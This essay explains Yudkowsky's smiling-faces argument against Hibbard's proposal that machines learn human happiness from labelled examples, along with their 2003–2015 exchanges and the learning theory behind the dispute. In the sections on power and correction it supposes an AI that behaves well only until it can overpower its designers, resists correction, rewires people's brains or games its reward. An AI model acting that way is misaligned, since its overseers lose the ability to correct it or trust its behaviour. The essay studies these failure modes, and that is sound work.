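# Learning Intended Concepts from Labelled Examples: The 2008 Smiling-Faces Argument for Alignment Failure

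## The 2001 proposal, the 2008 reply and the terms they use

The smiling-faces argument is a thought experiment about machines that learn what to value from examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research group now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented its best-known version in 2008. In it, engineers train a machine on pictures of happy, smiling people, then build a far more powerful machine whose aim is to produce more of whatever the first one learned to recognise. Yudkowsky argued that the learned category could match the engineers' idea of a smile on every picture they had and still include things they would never accept. A powerful enough machine would then make those things. His example was a galaxy covered in tiny molecular smiley-faces.

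The 2008 argument was a reply to Bill Hibbard, who worked on scientific visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In 2001 he had sketched a way of making future machines safe that begins with training on labelled examples. Hibbard and his critic argued about it on public mailing lists, sometimes rudely, and neither persuaded the other. They disagreed over whether labelled examples can teach a machine what a person means by a word like "happy". The question matters for any system that learns from human judgements, which now includes the main chatbots.

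### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard wrote *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) as a column for the periodical *Computer Graphics*, after a talk by the inventor Ray Kurzweil drew large crowds at a graphics conference. He thought intelligent machines would arrive within about a century and machines far more intelligent than people would follow soon after. He wanted to know what would keep them safe.

Hibbard objected to relying on laws such as the three laws of robotics that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov proposed in 1942, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer" hunting for loopholes. He preferred to work on the machines' motives. Animals learn because some experiences reinforce their behaviour and others discourage it, and a learning machine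 would need something with the same function. Hibbard proposed love for all humans, built in two steps.

In the first step, fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. In the second, engineers hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforces the machines' behaviour and human unhappiness discourages it. Hard-wiring means that the standard for what counts as happiness stays fixed once the simple machines have finished learning. Hibbard added that the complex machines could learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices, and could treat these predictions as values too, along with measures such as health and wealth.

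Hibbard himself warned that if engineers reduce a machine's values to a single number, such as average human happiness, they may reward it for causing the deaths of unhappy people. For example, five people who score 9, 8, 8, 7 and 1 on a ten-point scale average 6.6, but without the fifth person the average rises to 8. He instead took as his model a mother who values each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed. He also warned against giving machines any values in their own interest.

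This caution concerns how to add up happiness across people, and it assumes that the machine can already recognise happiness. Yudkowsky's objection concerns that earlier step of recognising it.

### The dispute, from 2003 to 2015

In May 2003, Hibbard criticised the safety guidelines of Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, on the SL4 mailing list. Hibbard (2003) wrote that an AI's initial values should be simple measures of human happiness, which the AI would elaborate as it learned, the way a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. Yudkowsky answered on 29 May that quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins would satisfy a standard based on faces, voices and body language. Hibbard replied the next day that no truly intelligent mind would settle for that. The famous later version of Yudkowsky's objection replaced the mannequins with smiley-faces,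 but most of the disagreement was already present in the 2003 exchange.

Hibbard's three-page symposium paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) changed the design to two learning processes that run side by side. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the humans it currently recognises. The second learns how to act, and is reinforced by happiness as the first process recognises it. The first process never stops learning, which Hibbard thought safer because the world would keep changing, especially once intelligent machines were changing it. To fix the averaging problem, he also suggested that the machine keep counting people after their deaths, at the unhappiest possible value. In the example above, the fifth person would then count as 0 and the average would fall to 6.4, so the machine would no longer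 gain from the death.

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković were editing. In it he quoted the 2001 column as an example of technical failure and asked whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with smiley-faces. On 5 June Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had mixed up Hibbard's idea with other people's, assumed a poor implementation, and attacked a position Hibbard had already replaced. Two days later Hibbard wrote that he did "repudiate" the claim that recognition of humans and their emotions should be hard-wired, and he asked Yudkowsky to quote the 2004 paper instead. But he was not sure that hard-wired recognition must end badly, since a superintelligence might see the problem and modify itself, and he still held that long-term human happiness should be the basic value.

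Yudkowsky gave several reasons for quoting the old text anyway. The editors had asked him to name people who held the views he was criticising, and most of the people he had in mind had put those views forward only in conversation or in hasty emails. Yudkowsky (2006) had looked for a journal citation and found the 2001 piece in what he called a peer-reviewed AI journal. That description was generous, since the періodical was about graphics and Hibbard had introduced the piece as a column. The 2001 paragraph also explained the whole idea to an outsider in a few sentences, and Yudkowsky could find nothing in the 2004 paper that did the same. His main reason was that he thought both versions had the same flaw, so it hardly mattered which one he quoted.

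Only the last of these reasons bears on whether the criticism was fair. The older text is a reasonable example if learning from human agreement fails in the same way as learning from human smiles, but if continual relearning changes the outcome, the chapter refuted a design that Hibbard had dropped. Yudkowsky offered a footnote and a link to a rebuttal. Hibbard accepted on 15 June, adding that he would step in if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. In his public rebuttal, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he was less conciliatory and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

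The chapter came out in 2008 as "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Yudkowsky (2008) kept the quotation and added the footnote, which describes the two-layer system of 2004. On 24 August 2008 he published the fullest statement of the argument in a blog post, *Magical Categories*. The post opens with a shorter extract from the column than the chapter used, leaving out the sentences about predicting future happiness. Near the end, Yudkowsky dismisses the 2004 revision in a few lines. He links to the email exchange but does not say that Hibbard had withdrawn the hard-wiring.

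Yudkowsky later restated the argument in two works. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a six-page conference paper shortened from a longer one, cites the 2001 column again as part of a general argument against simple designs that supposedly guarantee a good outcome. *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge, tells the story without mentioning Hibbard. Programmers show an AI happy, smiling humans and label them as high-value events. At first the AI makes real people smile, and the method appears to work. Later it invents molecular nanotechnology and makes smiley-faces. Yudkowsky describes the problem as technically difficult but does not call it unsolvable, and adds that people may have to solve it on the first try.

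By 2014, Hibbard had moved closer to his critic, Yudkowsky, in some ways. The title page of his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) lists him at Yudkowsky's institute as well as at Wisconsin, and in the book he credits Yudkowsky with leading the warnings about machines that follow simple instructions with harmful results. He still argued that machines should learn human values statistically, because people cannot write them down as rules.

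### The vocabulary, with one set of photographs

Suppose a company has 1,000 photographs of faces and pays someone to mark each one "smile" or "not smile". A photograph together with its mark is a *labelled example*. The *intended concept* is the category the company's designers have in mind, which extends to cases nobody has thought about yet, such as a grimace, a clown's painted mouth or a statue.

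A *classifier* is a program that takes in a photograph and returns a verdict, usually by computing a score, which might be 0.97 for a broad grin and 0.04 for a scowl. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its verdicts match the marks, a procedure called supervised learning. The *learned concept* is the rule that the finished program applies to these photographs and any other input, and nobody writes it down.

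A classifier could match every label by memorising the photographs, so the engineers keep some back. They might train it on 800, the *training set*, and test it on the other 200, the *test set*. If it gets 190 of the 200 right, its estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points (the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 200).

The 5% comes with a condition. It applies to new photographs only if they come from the same source as the test photographs. Statisticians express this by assuming that all the examples are independent and identically distributed, which means that each is a separate draw from one probability distribution. Call the distribution D, the classifier f, a photograph x and its correct mark y. The test then estimates

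P( f(x) ≠ y ), for pairs (x, y) drawn from D.

If the photographs start coming from somewhere else, the error rate might be 6% or 60%, and the test can't show which. When all 1,000 pictures are portraits of adults in good light, a molecular sculpture of a face is far outside D. A difference between the cases a system is trained on and the cases it is used on is called a *distribution shift*, and much of the argument in *Magical Categories* depends on it.

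The classifier can also be used to train a robot that tells jokes and photographs the listener after each one. The classifier scores each photograph, and training makes the robot tell high-scoring jokes more often. The score is a *reward*, and learning from rewards is *reinforcement learning*, the framework that Hibbard favoured throughout. (He told Yudkowsky in 2006 that by "supervised learning" he had meant any reinforcement that comes from outside trainers, so part of their quarrel was over words.) A classifier used this way is a *reward model*, a network that engineers train on human judgements and whose scores they then use to train another system. Hibbard did not use the term in 2001, but his first step produces something very like a reward model and his second step freezes it. Developers of language models now train reward models on people's ratings of answers.

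A *utility function* covers more ground. It gives a number U(o) to every outcome o that could come about, and an agent that has one chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over all the outcomes, and P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action. Suppose the robot's utility is the classifier's score. If a joke has an 80% chance of producing a face that scores 0.9 and a 20% chance of producing one that scores 0.1, its expected utility is 0.74, so the robot will prefer telling it to staying silent for a certain 0.3. Hibbard defends utility functions in his book because they can express any preferences that are complete (they rank every pair of outcomes) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C). Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that such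 functions cause problems when an agent has several independent aims that do not reduce to one another. This concern is related to Hibbard's own worry about single numbers.

Yudkowsky's 2015 essay also distinguishes an agent's utility function from its beliefs. Two machines can agree on every fact and still rank outcomes in opposite orders, so making a machine better informed does not by itself change its preferences.

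Reward is a signal that a system receives during training, whereas a utility function determines what an agent chooses. A system trained on a reward need not end up with that reward as its utility function. Hibbard wrote mostly about reinforcement, but the machine in Yudkowsky's argument directly maximises the classifier's output.

An *optimiser* is any process that searches for high-scoring options, and *optimisation pressure* is the strength of the search. The joke robot is a weak optimiser because it picks from only ten stored jokes. Whichever joke it picks, the next photograph will show a listener much like the people in the training set. A machine that can compare billions of plans, including plans to print or manufacture faces, is a strong optimiser. Both machines can use the same classifier, with a 5% error rate on the 200 photographs.

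## The argument from smiling faces, premise by premise

The steps below come from *Magical Categories* and Yudkowsky's 2006 emails to Hibbard. Yudkowsky never presented the argument as a numbered list.

1. Many different categories agree with any practical set of labelled examples.
2. The learner's inductive bias picks one of them. (Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples.)
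3. The boundary the designers want depends on considerations that played no part when they labelled the examples.
4. A powerful optimiser can produce cases unlike any that people labelled.
5. Of the cases inside the learned concept, it produces those that score well and cost little to make.
6. While the system is weak, it can score only by doing things its designers like, so its good behaviour does not reveal the error.

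The conclusion is that a machine can satisfy its designers throughout development and then, once powerful enough, fill the world with things they would reject.

Premises 1 to 3 explain how the learned concept can differ from the intended one. On their own they describe a fairly harmless fault, such as a photo program filing a cartoon under "people". Premises 4 to 6 explain how that fault becomes a catastrophe. All six depend on the assumption that the machine acts to maximise the classifier's output, which is how Yudkowsky read the second step of Hibbard's 2001 design.

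Yudkowsky's confidence in the conclusion varied. In the 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he wrote that an AI trained to make humans smile "may acquire" a utility function that tiny smiley faces would satisfy. Two years later he told Hibbard that the 2001 proposal does destroy the world. The premises about learning support only the weaker claim, because even if many categories fit the examples and the learner's bias determines which one it learns, it might still learn the right one.

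### Two ways to sort the same pictures

Yudkowsky first wrote his main example in an email to Hibbard on 12 June 2006, and he revised it for the 2008 post. In the post, the training data consist of eleven labelled pictures. The machine then becomes superintelligent and encounters eleven new, unlabelled items. The table shows two ways of sorting all 22.

| Items | Label | Sorting the designers want | Rival sorting |
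| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 smiles | + | + | + |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, 1 boat, 1 car | − | − | − |
| 1 new smile | none | + | + |
| 2 molecular smiley-faces | none | − | + |
| 2 new frowns, 2 new cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | none | − | − |

Both sortings match every label, and they agree on nine of the eleven new items. Yudkowsky did not say what rule might produce the rival sorting. One possibility is that the designers have in mind a smiling human face, while the machine has learned to look for two eye-like spots above an upturned curve. Frowns, cats, boats and most cars fail both tests.

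According to Yudkowsky, the machine's sorting depends on how it generalises, and whether that sorting is correct depends on what the designers want. The pictures don't contain either piece of information. There are 2,048 ways (2 to the power of 11) to sort the eleven new items, all consistent with the labels, though most are too strange for any sensible learner to produce.

The negative examples in the 2006 version were dogs, cats, boats and a car, with no frowns, so a rule that accepts any human face would have fitted them. The frowns in the 2008 version exclude that rule, so extra labels can evidently help. This raises the question of why the designers don't add a molecular smiley-face as a negative example. Hibbard made much the same point in 2006, when he noted that even simple neural networks can learn to distinguish tiny smiley-faces from human faces.

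That would settle this example. Yudkowsky answered that the designers would have to think of all the others too, such as a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face, or a tiny agent with a happiness counter set to an absurdly large number. He thought the general problem could be solved, but not by patching one case at a time.

The third premise explains why Yudkowsky expected the list of cases to be so long. He argued that when people reject a molecular smiley-face, they are relying on their plans for the machine. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. That person could have given the same labels to the same eleven pictures. Yudkowsky called such a category *unnatural*, meaning that its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. He compared the smile case to the dispute over Terri Schiavo's life support, which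 nobody could have settled with pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks.

Molecular smiley-faces are a weak example of the third premise. A learner can exclude them without knowing anything about the designers' values, because all the positive examples were human faces and these are not. The premise matters more for a smile caused by a drug or surgery, where the face is human and the objection is to how the smile was produced.

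### Telling things apart and classifying them

Hibbard thought the scenario contradicted itself. He wrote that Yudkowsky's machine is intelligent enough to control a galaxy, yet so unintelligent that it can't distinguish a tiny smiley-face from a human face.

Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had confused telling pictures apart with classifying them as the designer would. A program can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but this comparison doesn't determine which pictures the designer would count as smiles. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each stored as one bit, and there is no 65,537th bit to record whether the picture counts as a smile. A superintelligence could see every difference between a molecule and a face and still count both as smiles, just as a person can tell a grin from a smirk and count both as smiles.

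The argument works only if the machine can distinguish human smiles from molecular smiley-faces. A later commenter on *Magical Categories* noted that a machine unable to do this could not aim for the molecular kind in particular. The part of the machine that makes plans must represent that molecular smiley-faces take far fewer resources to make, but the part that assigns scores can ignore this. Hibbard's 2001 design keeps the two parts separate, so one machine can contain a brilliant planner and a crude recogniser without contradiction.

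Another commenter pointed out that people are like this too. They keep photographs of their families, drink diet soda and watch *Friends*, and knowing that these are substitutes does not take away the appeal. The comparison is fair, but people also turn down most substitutes. Hibbard, for example, wrote in 2003 that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

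Hibbard also argued that a crude recogniser would be bad engineering. He wrote in his first response to the draft chapter that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will be able to build recognition more accurate than any human's. But engineers measure accuracy on some set of cases, so a recogniser could be better than people at reading photographs of faces and still misclassify the molecules.

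Hibbard made his best argument on 15 June 2006. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion to speak of classifying "in the same way humans do", and said that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to do so if it was rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications. People depend on shared classifications all the time, and almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley-face is not a human. He still called the scenario inconsistent, but this argument is a different objection, about the learner's bias. He was in effect saying that a capable learner with the right reward will generalise as people do.

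Yudkowsky had no proof that it wouldn't. He had told Hibbard three days earlier that a planet-sized neural network would make the same mistakes as a small one if given the same examples. That is true only if the large network generalises in the same way as the small one, which the premises don't guarantee. The exchange answers the charge of contradiction, but the second premise remains an open empirical question.

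Eight years later, Loosemore (2014) revived the charge in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, asking why such a machine could not contain code that compares its motives with what its programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had already told Hibbard that the AI "*is* the code", meaning that there is no separate mind to read the program and reject it if the result looks wrong. In a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky adds that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains.

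Loosemore found this odd, because a machine that must check with its programmers before acting would have to ask them before it rewired them. His objection holds if the check is a rule that the machine must ask before it acts, but Yudkowsky is right if the check is another score for the machine to maximise.

Loosemore objected more broadly that such scenarios assume a logic-based machine with an explicit utility function. He wrote that nobody had built a human-level machine of that kind, whereas about seven billion human minds work by balancing many weak constraints at once. This objection disputes the background assumption that the machine maximises one fixed score, rather than any of the numbered premises.

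### Legg's objection that intelligence requires good abstractions

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, agreed in the comments under *Magical Categories* that happy faces are a bad thing to maximise. But he thought intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not make smiley-faces because it mistook smiling faces for happy people. He thought a system trained from scratch on a few biased pictures might make that mistake, but a machine with information from many sources would form good models of happiness, kindness and wisdom. He suspected that engineers could then look inside the machine and make those models its goals without much trouble.

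Yudkowsky answered that any given example fits more than one deep abstraction. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource. Legg replied that categories exist in the world in some sense, because the world has structure. He had formed the idea of a solid object before he knew any words for it, and he expected a general intelligence to pick up such regularities even when it had no immediate use for them.

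Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He said that some structure is useful for prediction whatever the agent wants, but that the structure an agent needs for decisions can depend heavily on its values. He gave the example of poisons, which nobody would group together by looking at the substances alone, because they are united by their effect on a complicated human body. Someone who wants to predict deaths can still find the category and test its boundary by experiment.

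He thought morality was harder. A machine built to predict what makes people say yes will form a category that includes cocaine, arguments with hidden flaws and alterations to people's brains. Prediction doesn't require separating what is right from what people can be brought to call right. Similarly, if Bob believes that a locked safe contains a diamond, you need to know what he believes to predict what he does, but you can ignore whether the diamond is there.

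Legg was not persuaded. He thought a machine could learn about morality indirectly, just as he had learned from the story of Socrates that hemlock is poisonous without, as far as he could recall, ever seeing the plant. People discuss morality in soap operas, in political debates and on the phone after a break-up. Legg thought a machine surrounded by people would understand human morality as it currently is, but would not necessarily adopt it as its goal.

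I think Legg had the better of the argument about ordinary concepts.

If he is right, a broadly trained learner has something close to the intended concept of a smile before anyone shows it a labelled example, and a few labels may be enough to identify that concept. Yudkowsky's replies are mostly about an idealised notion of rightness, which is much harder to learn. Even for that, he allowed that the step from an accurate model of human moral reasoning to the idealised version might be short enough for programmers to manage.

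Legg's claim weakens the premises about learning, but it does not establish which of the machine's many concepts becomes its goal. In Hibbard's 2001 design, the labels have to select that concept, and "a face that people would label happy" fits them as well as "a happy person" does. Legg suggested looking inside the machine and choosing the concept directly, but that would be a different design.

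### What a powerful machine does with the error

In his email to Hibbard of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky explained why the problem appears only once the AI is powerful enough. A young AI cannot tile the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces, so its trainers never get the chance to label one "not a smile". Once the AI can make them, their vast number outweighs people's frantic frowns.

Because the machine adds up scores, the resources needed to produce each smile matter. Suppose the classifier gives a real smile 0.97 and a molecular smiley-face only 0.60, and that the resources needed to keep one person smiling would make a billion molecular smiley-faces. The person would add 0.97 to the total, and the molecules would add 600 million. The machine would therefore get a higher total by making the molecules, even though each one scores lower than a real smile.

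A machine that averaged its scores would behave differently, since 0.60 is worse than 0.97 however many molecules there are. Hibbard had asked Yudkowsky to consider roughly this kind of machine, one that combines people's happiness in a way that gives it no motive to increase their number. Averaging removes the advantage of things that are easy to make in large numbers, but the machine would still seek high scores. If it could build something that the classifier counts as a person and scores at 0.99, it would prefer that to the real people at 0.97. Yudkowsky dismissed all of Hibbard's refinements as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, which was too quick, because this one changes which classifier errors would do harm.

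The search also makes small errors matter more. In the 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky imagines a million training cases and a learner that draws the simplest boundary around the positive ones. He says we cannot assume that this boundary will exclude *every* molecular smiley-face the AI could engineer. The boundary has to be right everywhere the AI can reach, because a single error the AI can exploit is enough to defeat the designers' intent. This is the best reason for moving from "may" to "does", and it becomes stronger as the search becomes more thorough.

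Good behaviour early on could mislead the designers. The machine may be too weak to do anything except please people, or it may understand that they would stop it if it tried anything else. In 2003, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the method would appear to work until the AI could replace humans with mannequins, or until it calculated that it could win the resulting fight. A commenter on the 2008 post thought that any machine that understood its situation would behave well mainly for the second reason. The few smiles it could get from its programmers would be trivial next to what it could make later, so it would please them mainly to keep their trust.

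The sixth premise holds if engineers only watch what the machine does. But they can also test the classifier directly by showing it a drawing of a molecular smiley-face and reading the score, even if the machine can't make one. Such tests can find the error before the machine has any power, but only for cases that somebody thinks to draw.

### A correct boundary around the wrong thing

Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that the training has worked perfectly, so the learned concept covers every facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. While the machine is weak, it gets smiles by pleasing its programmers. When it is powerful enough, it rips off people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and starts copying them.

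Here the machine classifies everything correctly, but a smile is only a *proxy*, a measurable or learned stand-in for what people want. This failure does not depend on the premises about learning, and neither better labels nor a better inductive bias would prevent it. The premises about power still apply, because the machine finds an easy way to produce smiles, one that nobody considered during training.

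Hibbard could fairly object that he had never asked for smiles, since his machines were to recognise happiness from voices and body language as well as faces. But a recogniser's score f(x) depends only on the signals x it receives, so a happy person and a manufactured copy that produce the same signals get the same score. The mannequins Yudkowsky described in 2003 were copies of this kind.

This failure also limits how much the machine's intelligence can help. Yudkowsky told Legg that if a superintelligence never confuses smiles with happiness, it will go on pursuing smiles, because its designers reinforced smiles.

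In June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, another member of the SL4 mailing list, objected that a machine rewarded for human happiness would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the machine should have a better target, long-term life satisfaction. He argued that most people see this in those who are active and have love and meaningful work, not in someone whose brain is permanently stimulated, and he was confident that the machine would make the same judgement. Powell answered that he would leave people's brains alone because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine would pursue only what made them happy. Hibbard said that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions.

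Life satisfaction is a better target than smiles, but it is harder to teach from examples. By switching to it, Hibbard avoids the second failure (choosing the wrong target) but makes the first (learning the wrong concept) more likely. He is confident that the machine will recognise satisfaction as people do, which is the same claim about learning that he made for smiles.

### Letting people correct the definition

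Hibbard's 2004 revision addresses both failures, because in that design people keep telling the machine what counts as happiness and can label cases that nobody labelled in advance. If the machine makes one molecular smiley-face, or wires up one person's face, people can object, and the recogniser can change before the machine does it a billion more times.

Yudkowsky thought the problem would recur because the machine would now need a learned concept of a person agreeing, which has unlabelled cases of its own. In his email to Hibbard of 12 June 2006, he imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" The 2008 post extends the example to a machine that mass-produces things that resemble, by its own standards, programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. If these things count as people, their approval makes hydrogen count as happiness, and hydrogen atoms are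 easy to make. He had described a simpler version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where users press a reward button when the AI pleases them and the AI then tiles the solar system with representations of its total reward.

Whether the 2004 machine would do this depends on how it ranks its plans, which Hibbard did not specify. In his design, only happiness reinforces outward behaviour, so the part of the machine that acts gains nothing from approval itself. But if that part ranks plans by the verdicts the recogniser will give in the future, it can raise its score by loosening the definition. A commenter on *Magical Categories* similarly argued that the simplest way to maximise a changeable goal is to change it into something easy.

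If the machine instead ranks its plans by its recogniser's current classifications, it has no use for molecular speakers, but it does have a reason to resist correction. If the recogniser classifies molecular smiley-faces as happy, a correction would stop the machine from making them, which would be an enormous loss by its current standard.

The 2001 and 2004 proposals still differ in how long people can correct errors, though this difference may not last. Under the 2001 design, an error becomes permanent when the engineers fix the recogniser in place, whereas under the 2004 design people can keep correcting errors until the machine can manipulate or overpower them.

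## Inductive bias: why examples alone do not fix a concept

The argument's first two premises are that many categories fit any practical set of labels, and that the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Both follow from counting, as a very small case shows.

### Counting the categories

Suppose a machine describes every object by two yes-or-no attributes, whether it is human and whether it has an upturned mouth. That allows four kinds of object: smiling people, unsmiling people, smiley-faces, and things like boats that have neither attribute. A category either includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible categories. Labelling an example of a new kind rules out half of the remaining categories. If the designers label a smiling person as positive, and an unsmiling person and a boat as negative, two categories remain, one containing only smiling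 people and the other also containing smiley-faces.

With n yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^n possible objects. A category can include or exclude each object, so there are 2^(2^n) possible categories. With 16 attributes, there are 65,536 objects, and the number of categories has 19,729 digits. The number is far larger for Yudkowsky's black-and-white picture, where each of the 65,536 pixels is an attribute. *Magical Categories* gives the number of ways to sort such pictures as 2^(2^65,536).

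Yudkowsky had worked through a smaller case in an earlier post, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, using an example from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. A program has to learn which days are good for tennis from the sky (three possible values) and the temperature, humidity and wind (two each). There are 24 kinds of day, and therefore 16,777,216 categories of days. A program that allows every category has no basis for classifying a kind of day it hasn't seen. If it allows only rules that fix some attributes and ignore the rest, such as "warm and humid", there are 109 possibilities, including one that rejects every day, and about seven well-chosen examples can single one out. However, the program can then never learn "sunny or warm", because no rule of this form expresses it. Yudkowsky concluded that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", since the bias eliminates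 vastly more categories than the evidence does.

Without any bias, the program can only guess. For any unlabelled object, exactly half of the categories that fit the labels include it, so every learning method, averaged over all those categories, gets half of its verdicts on unlabelled objects right. This is a simple case of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. The theorems do not rule out learning. As Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI*, the average matters only if real problems come at random from the set of all possible problems, which they don't. A learner can beat guessing if its bias suits the problems it meets.

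### Grue, and why "choose the simplest rule" is not enough

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known illustration in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. If that date is 2050, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but an emerald first dug up in 2051 would be green according to one and blue according to the other.

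Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the words you start with. "Green" seems simpler to us because it doesn't mention a date. But let *bleen* be the reverse of grue (blue if examined before 2050, otherwise green). Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem more complicated to them. Goodman thought we prefer "green" because of its long record of use in past predictions.

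Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves a general version of this point for rules that a computer can generate. One can measure a rule's simplicity by the length of its shortest description in some language. But for any finite set of rules that fit a finite set of observations, one can choose a language that ranks those rules in any order, and no language is privileged as the simplest. Learning is still possible, because switching languages changes the length of a description by at most a fixed amount, which enough further evidence will outweigh. But that evidence must include cases where the rules disagree, so observing emeralds before 2050 cannot distinguish rules that differ only about emeralds after 2050.

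Grue is an artificial category, and nobody expects a machine to learn it. Smiley faces are a more worrying example because the rival rule ("an upturned mouth") is short in most languages.

### How many examples are enough

Learning theory gives a number for how far a restricted set of rules helps. Suppose that the learner considers a finite set of rules H, one of which is correct. It sees m labelled examples, each an independent draw from one source D, and settles on some rule that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule's error rate on new cases from D will be at most ε, provided that

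m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of rules in H and ln is the natural logarithm. The designers choose ε, the error rate they will accept, and δ, the chance they will accept of drawing a misleading set of examples.

The bound has a short proof. A rule whose error rate exceeds ε fits any one example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that at least one fits all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

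In the 16-attribute example, suppose the learner must reach 1% error with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05). If H contains every category, ln|H| is 65,536 × ln 2, or about 45,426, and the bound requires about 4.5 million examples, even though only 65,536 objects exist. The number is so large because the bound has to hold for every possible source and random draws repeat objects. If all the objects came up equally often, around 300,000 draws would cover 99% of them. Either way, the learner has to see nearly every object, so it has not generalised at all.

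Suppose instead that H contains only simple conjunctions, which require each attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. There are 3^16 of these, about 43 million. The natural logarithm of this number is 17.6, so about 2,100 examples are enough.

That is a huge reduction, but the guarantee covers only cases drawn from D. Suppose D includes people, cats and boats, but no smiley-faces. "Upturned mouth" and "human with an upturned mouth" are both simple conjunctions with an error rate of zero on D, so the learner may return either one. A million more examples from D wouldn't change that, because smiley-faces have zero probability under D and errors on them never count.

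### The objection that counting proves too much

The bound above gives no useful guarantee for a modern neural network. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted the labels. A network that can fit every labelling of m pictures can represent at least 2^m rules, so ln|H| is at least 0.69m. The bound then requires m to be at least 0.69m/ε, which is impossible for any error rate ε below 69%. Yet the same kinds of network classify new pictures well when trained on true labels. The number of rules a network could represent is evidently a poor guide to what it will learn.

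*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that the theory of learning did not need rewriting to explain this, although many researchers thought it did. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, reproduces the effect with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method that can also fit noisy labels perfectly and still generalise reasonably well. He attributes the effect to what he calls a soft inductive bias, meaning that the learner prefers some solutions to others but rules none out.

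Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many terms. If the data lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves also pass through every point. A penalty that grows with the order of each term makes the fit straight, because the higher-order terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit. When Wilson compared polynomials on three problems of varying complexity, a 15th-order one with this penalty did at least as well as both a 2nd-order one and an unpenalised 15th-order one, whatever the size of the training set. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, had already distinguished which solutions a model can represent from how much prior probability it gives each.

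There is a bound to match. Give each rule h a weight P(h) before seeing any data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The bound now depends on the weight of the rule the network learns, rather than on the size of H. One choice is P(h) = 2^(−k) for a rule that takes k bits to write down. With a million examples and δ = 0.05 again, a trained network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. A rule that has memorised a million coin-flip labels will need about a million bits, which raises the margin to 59 points and so allows an error rate worse than guessing. The theory can therefore distinguish a network that has found a pattern from one that has memorised noise, even if both have the same architecture.

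In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) use this success to criticise the argument that training will probably produce a schemer (an AI that feigns good behaviour while it pursues other aims) because far more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. They parody it by arguing that training should produce networks that memorise the training data, because far more functions memorise the data than generalise from it.

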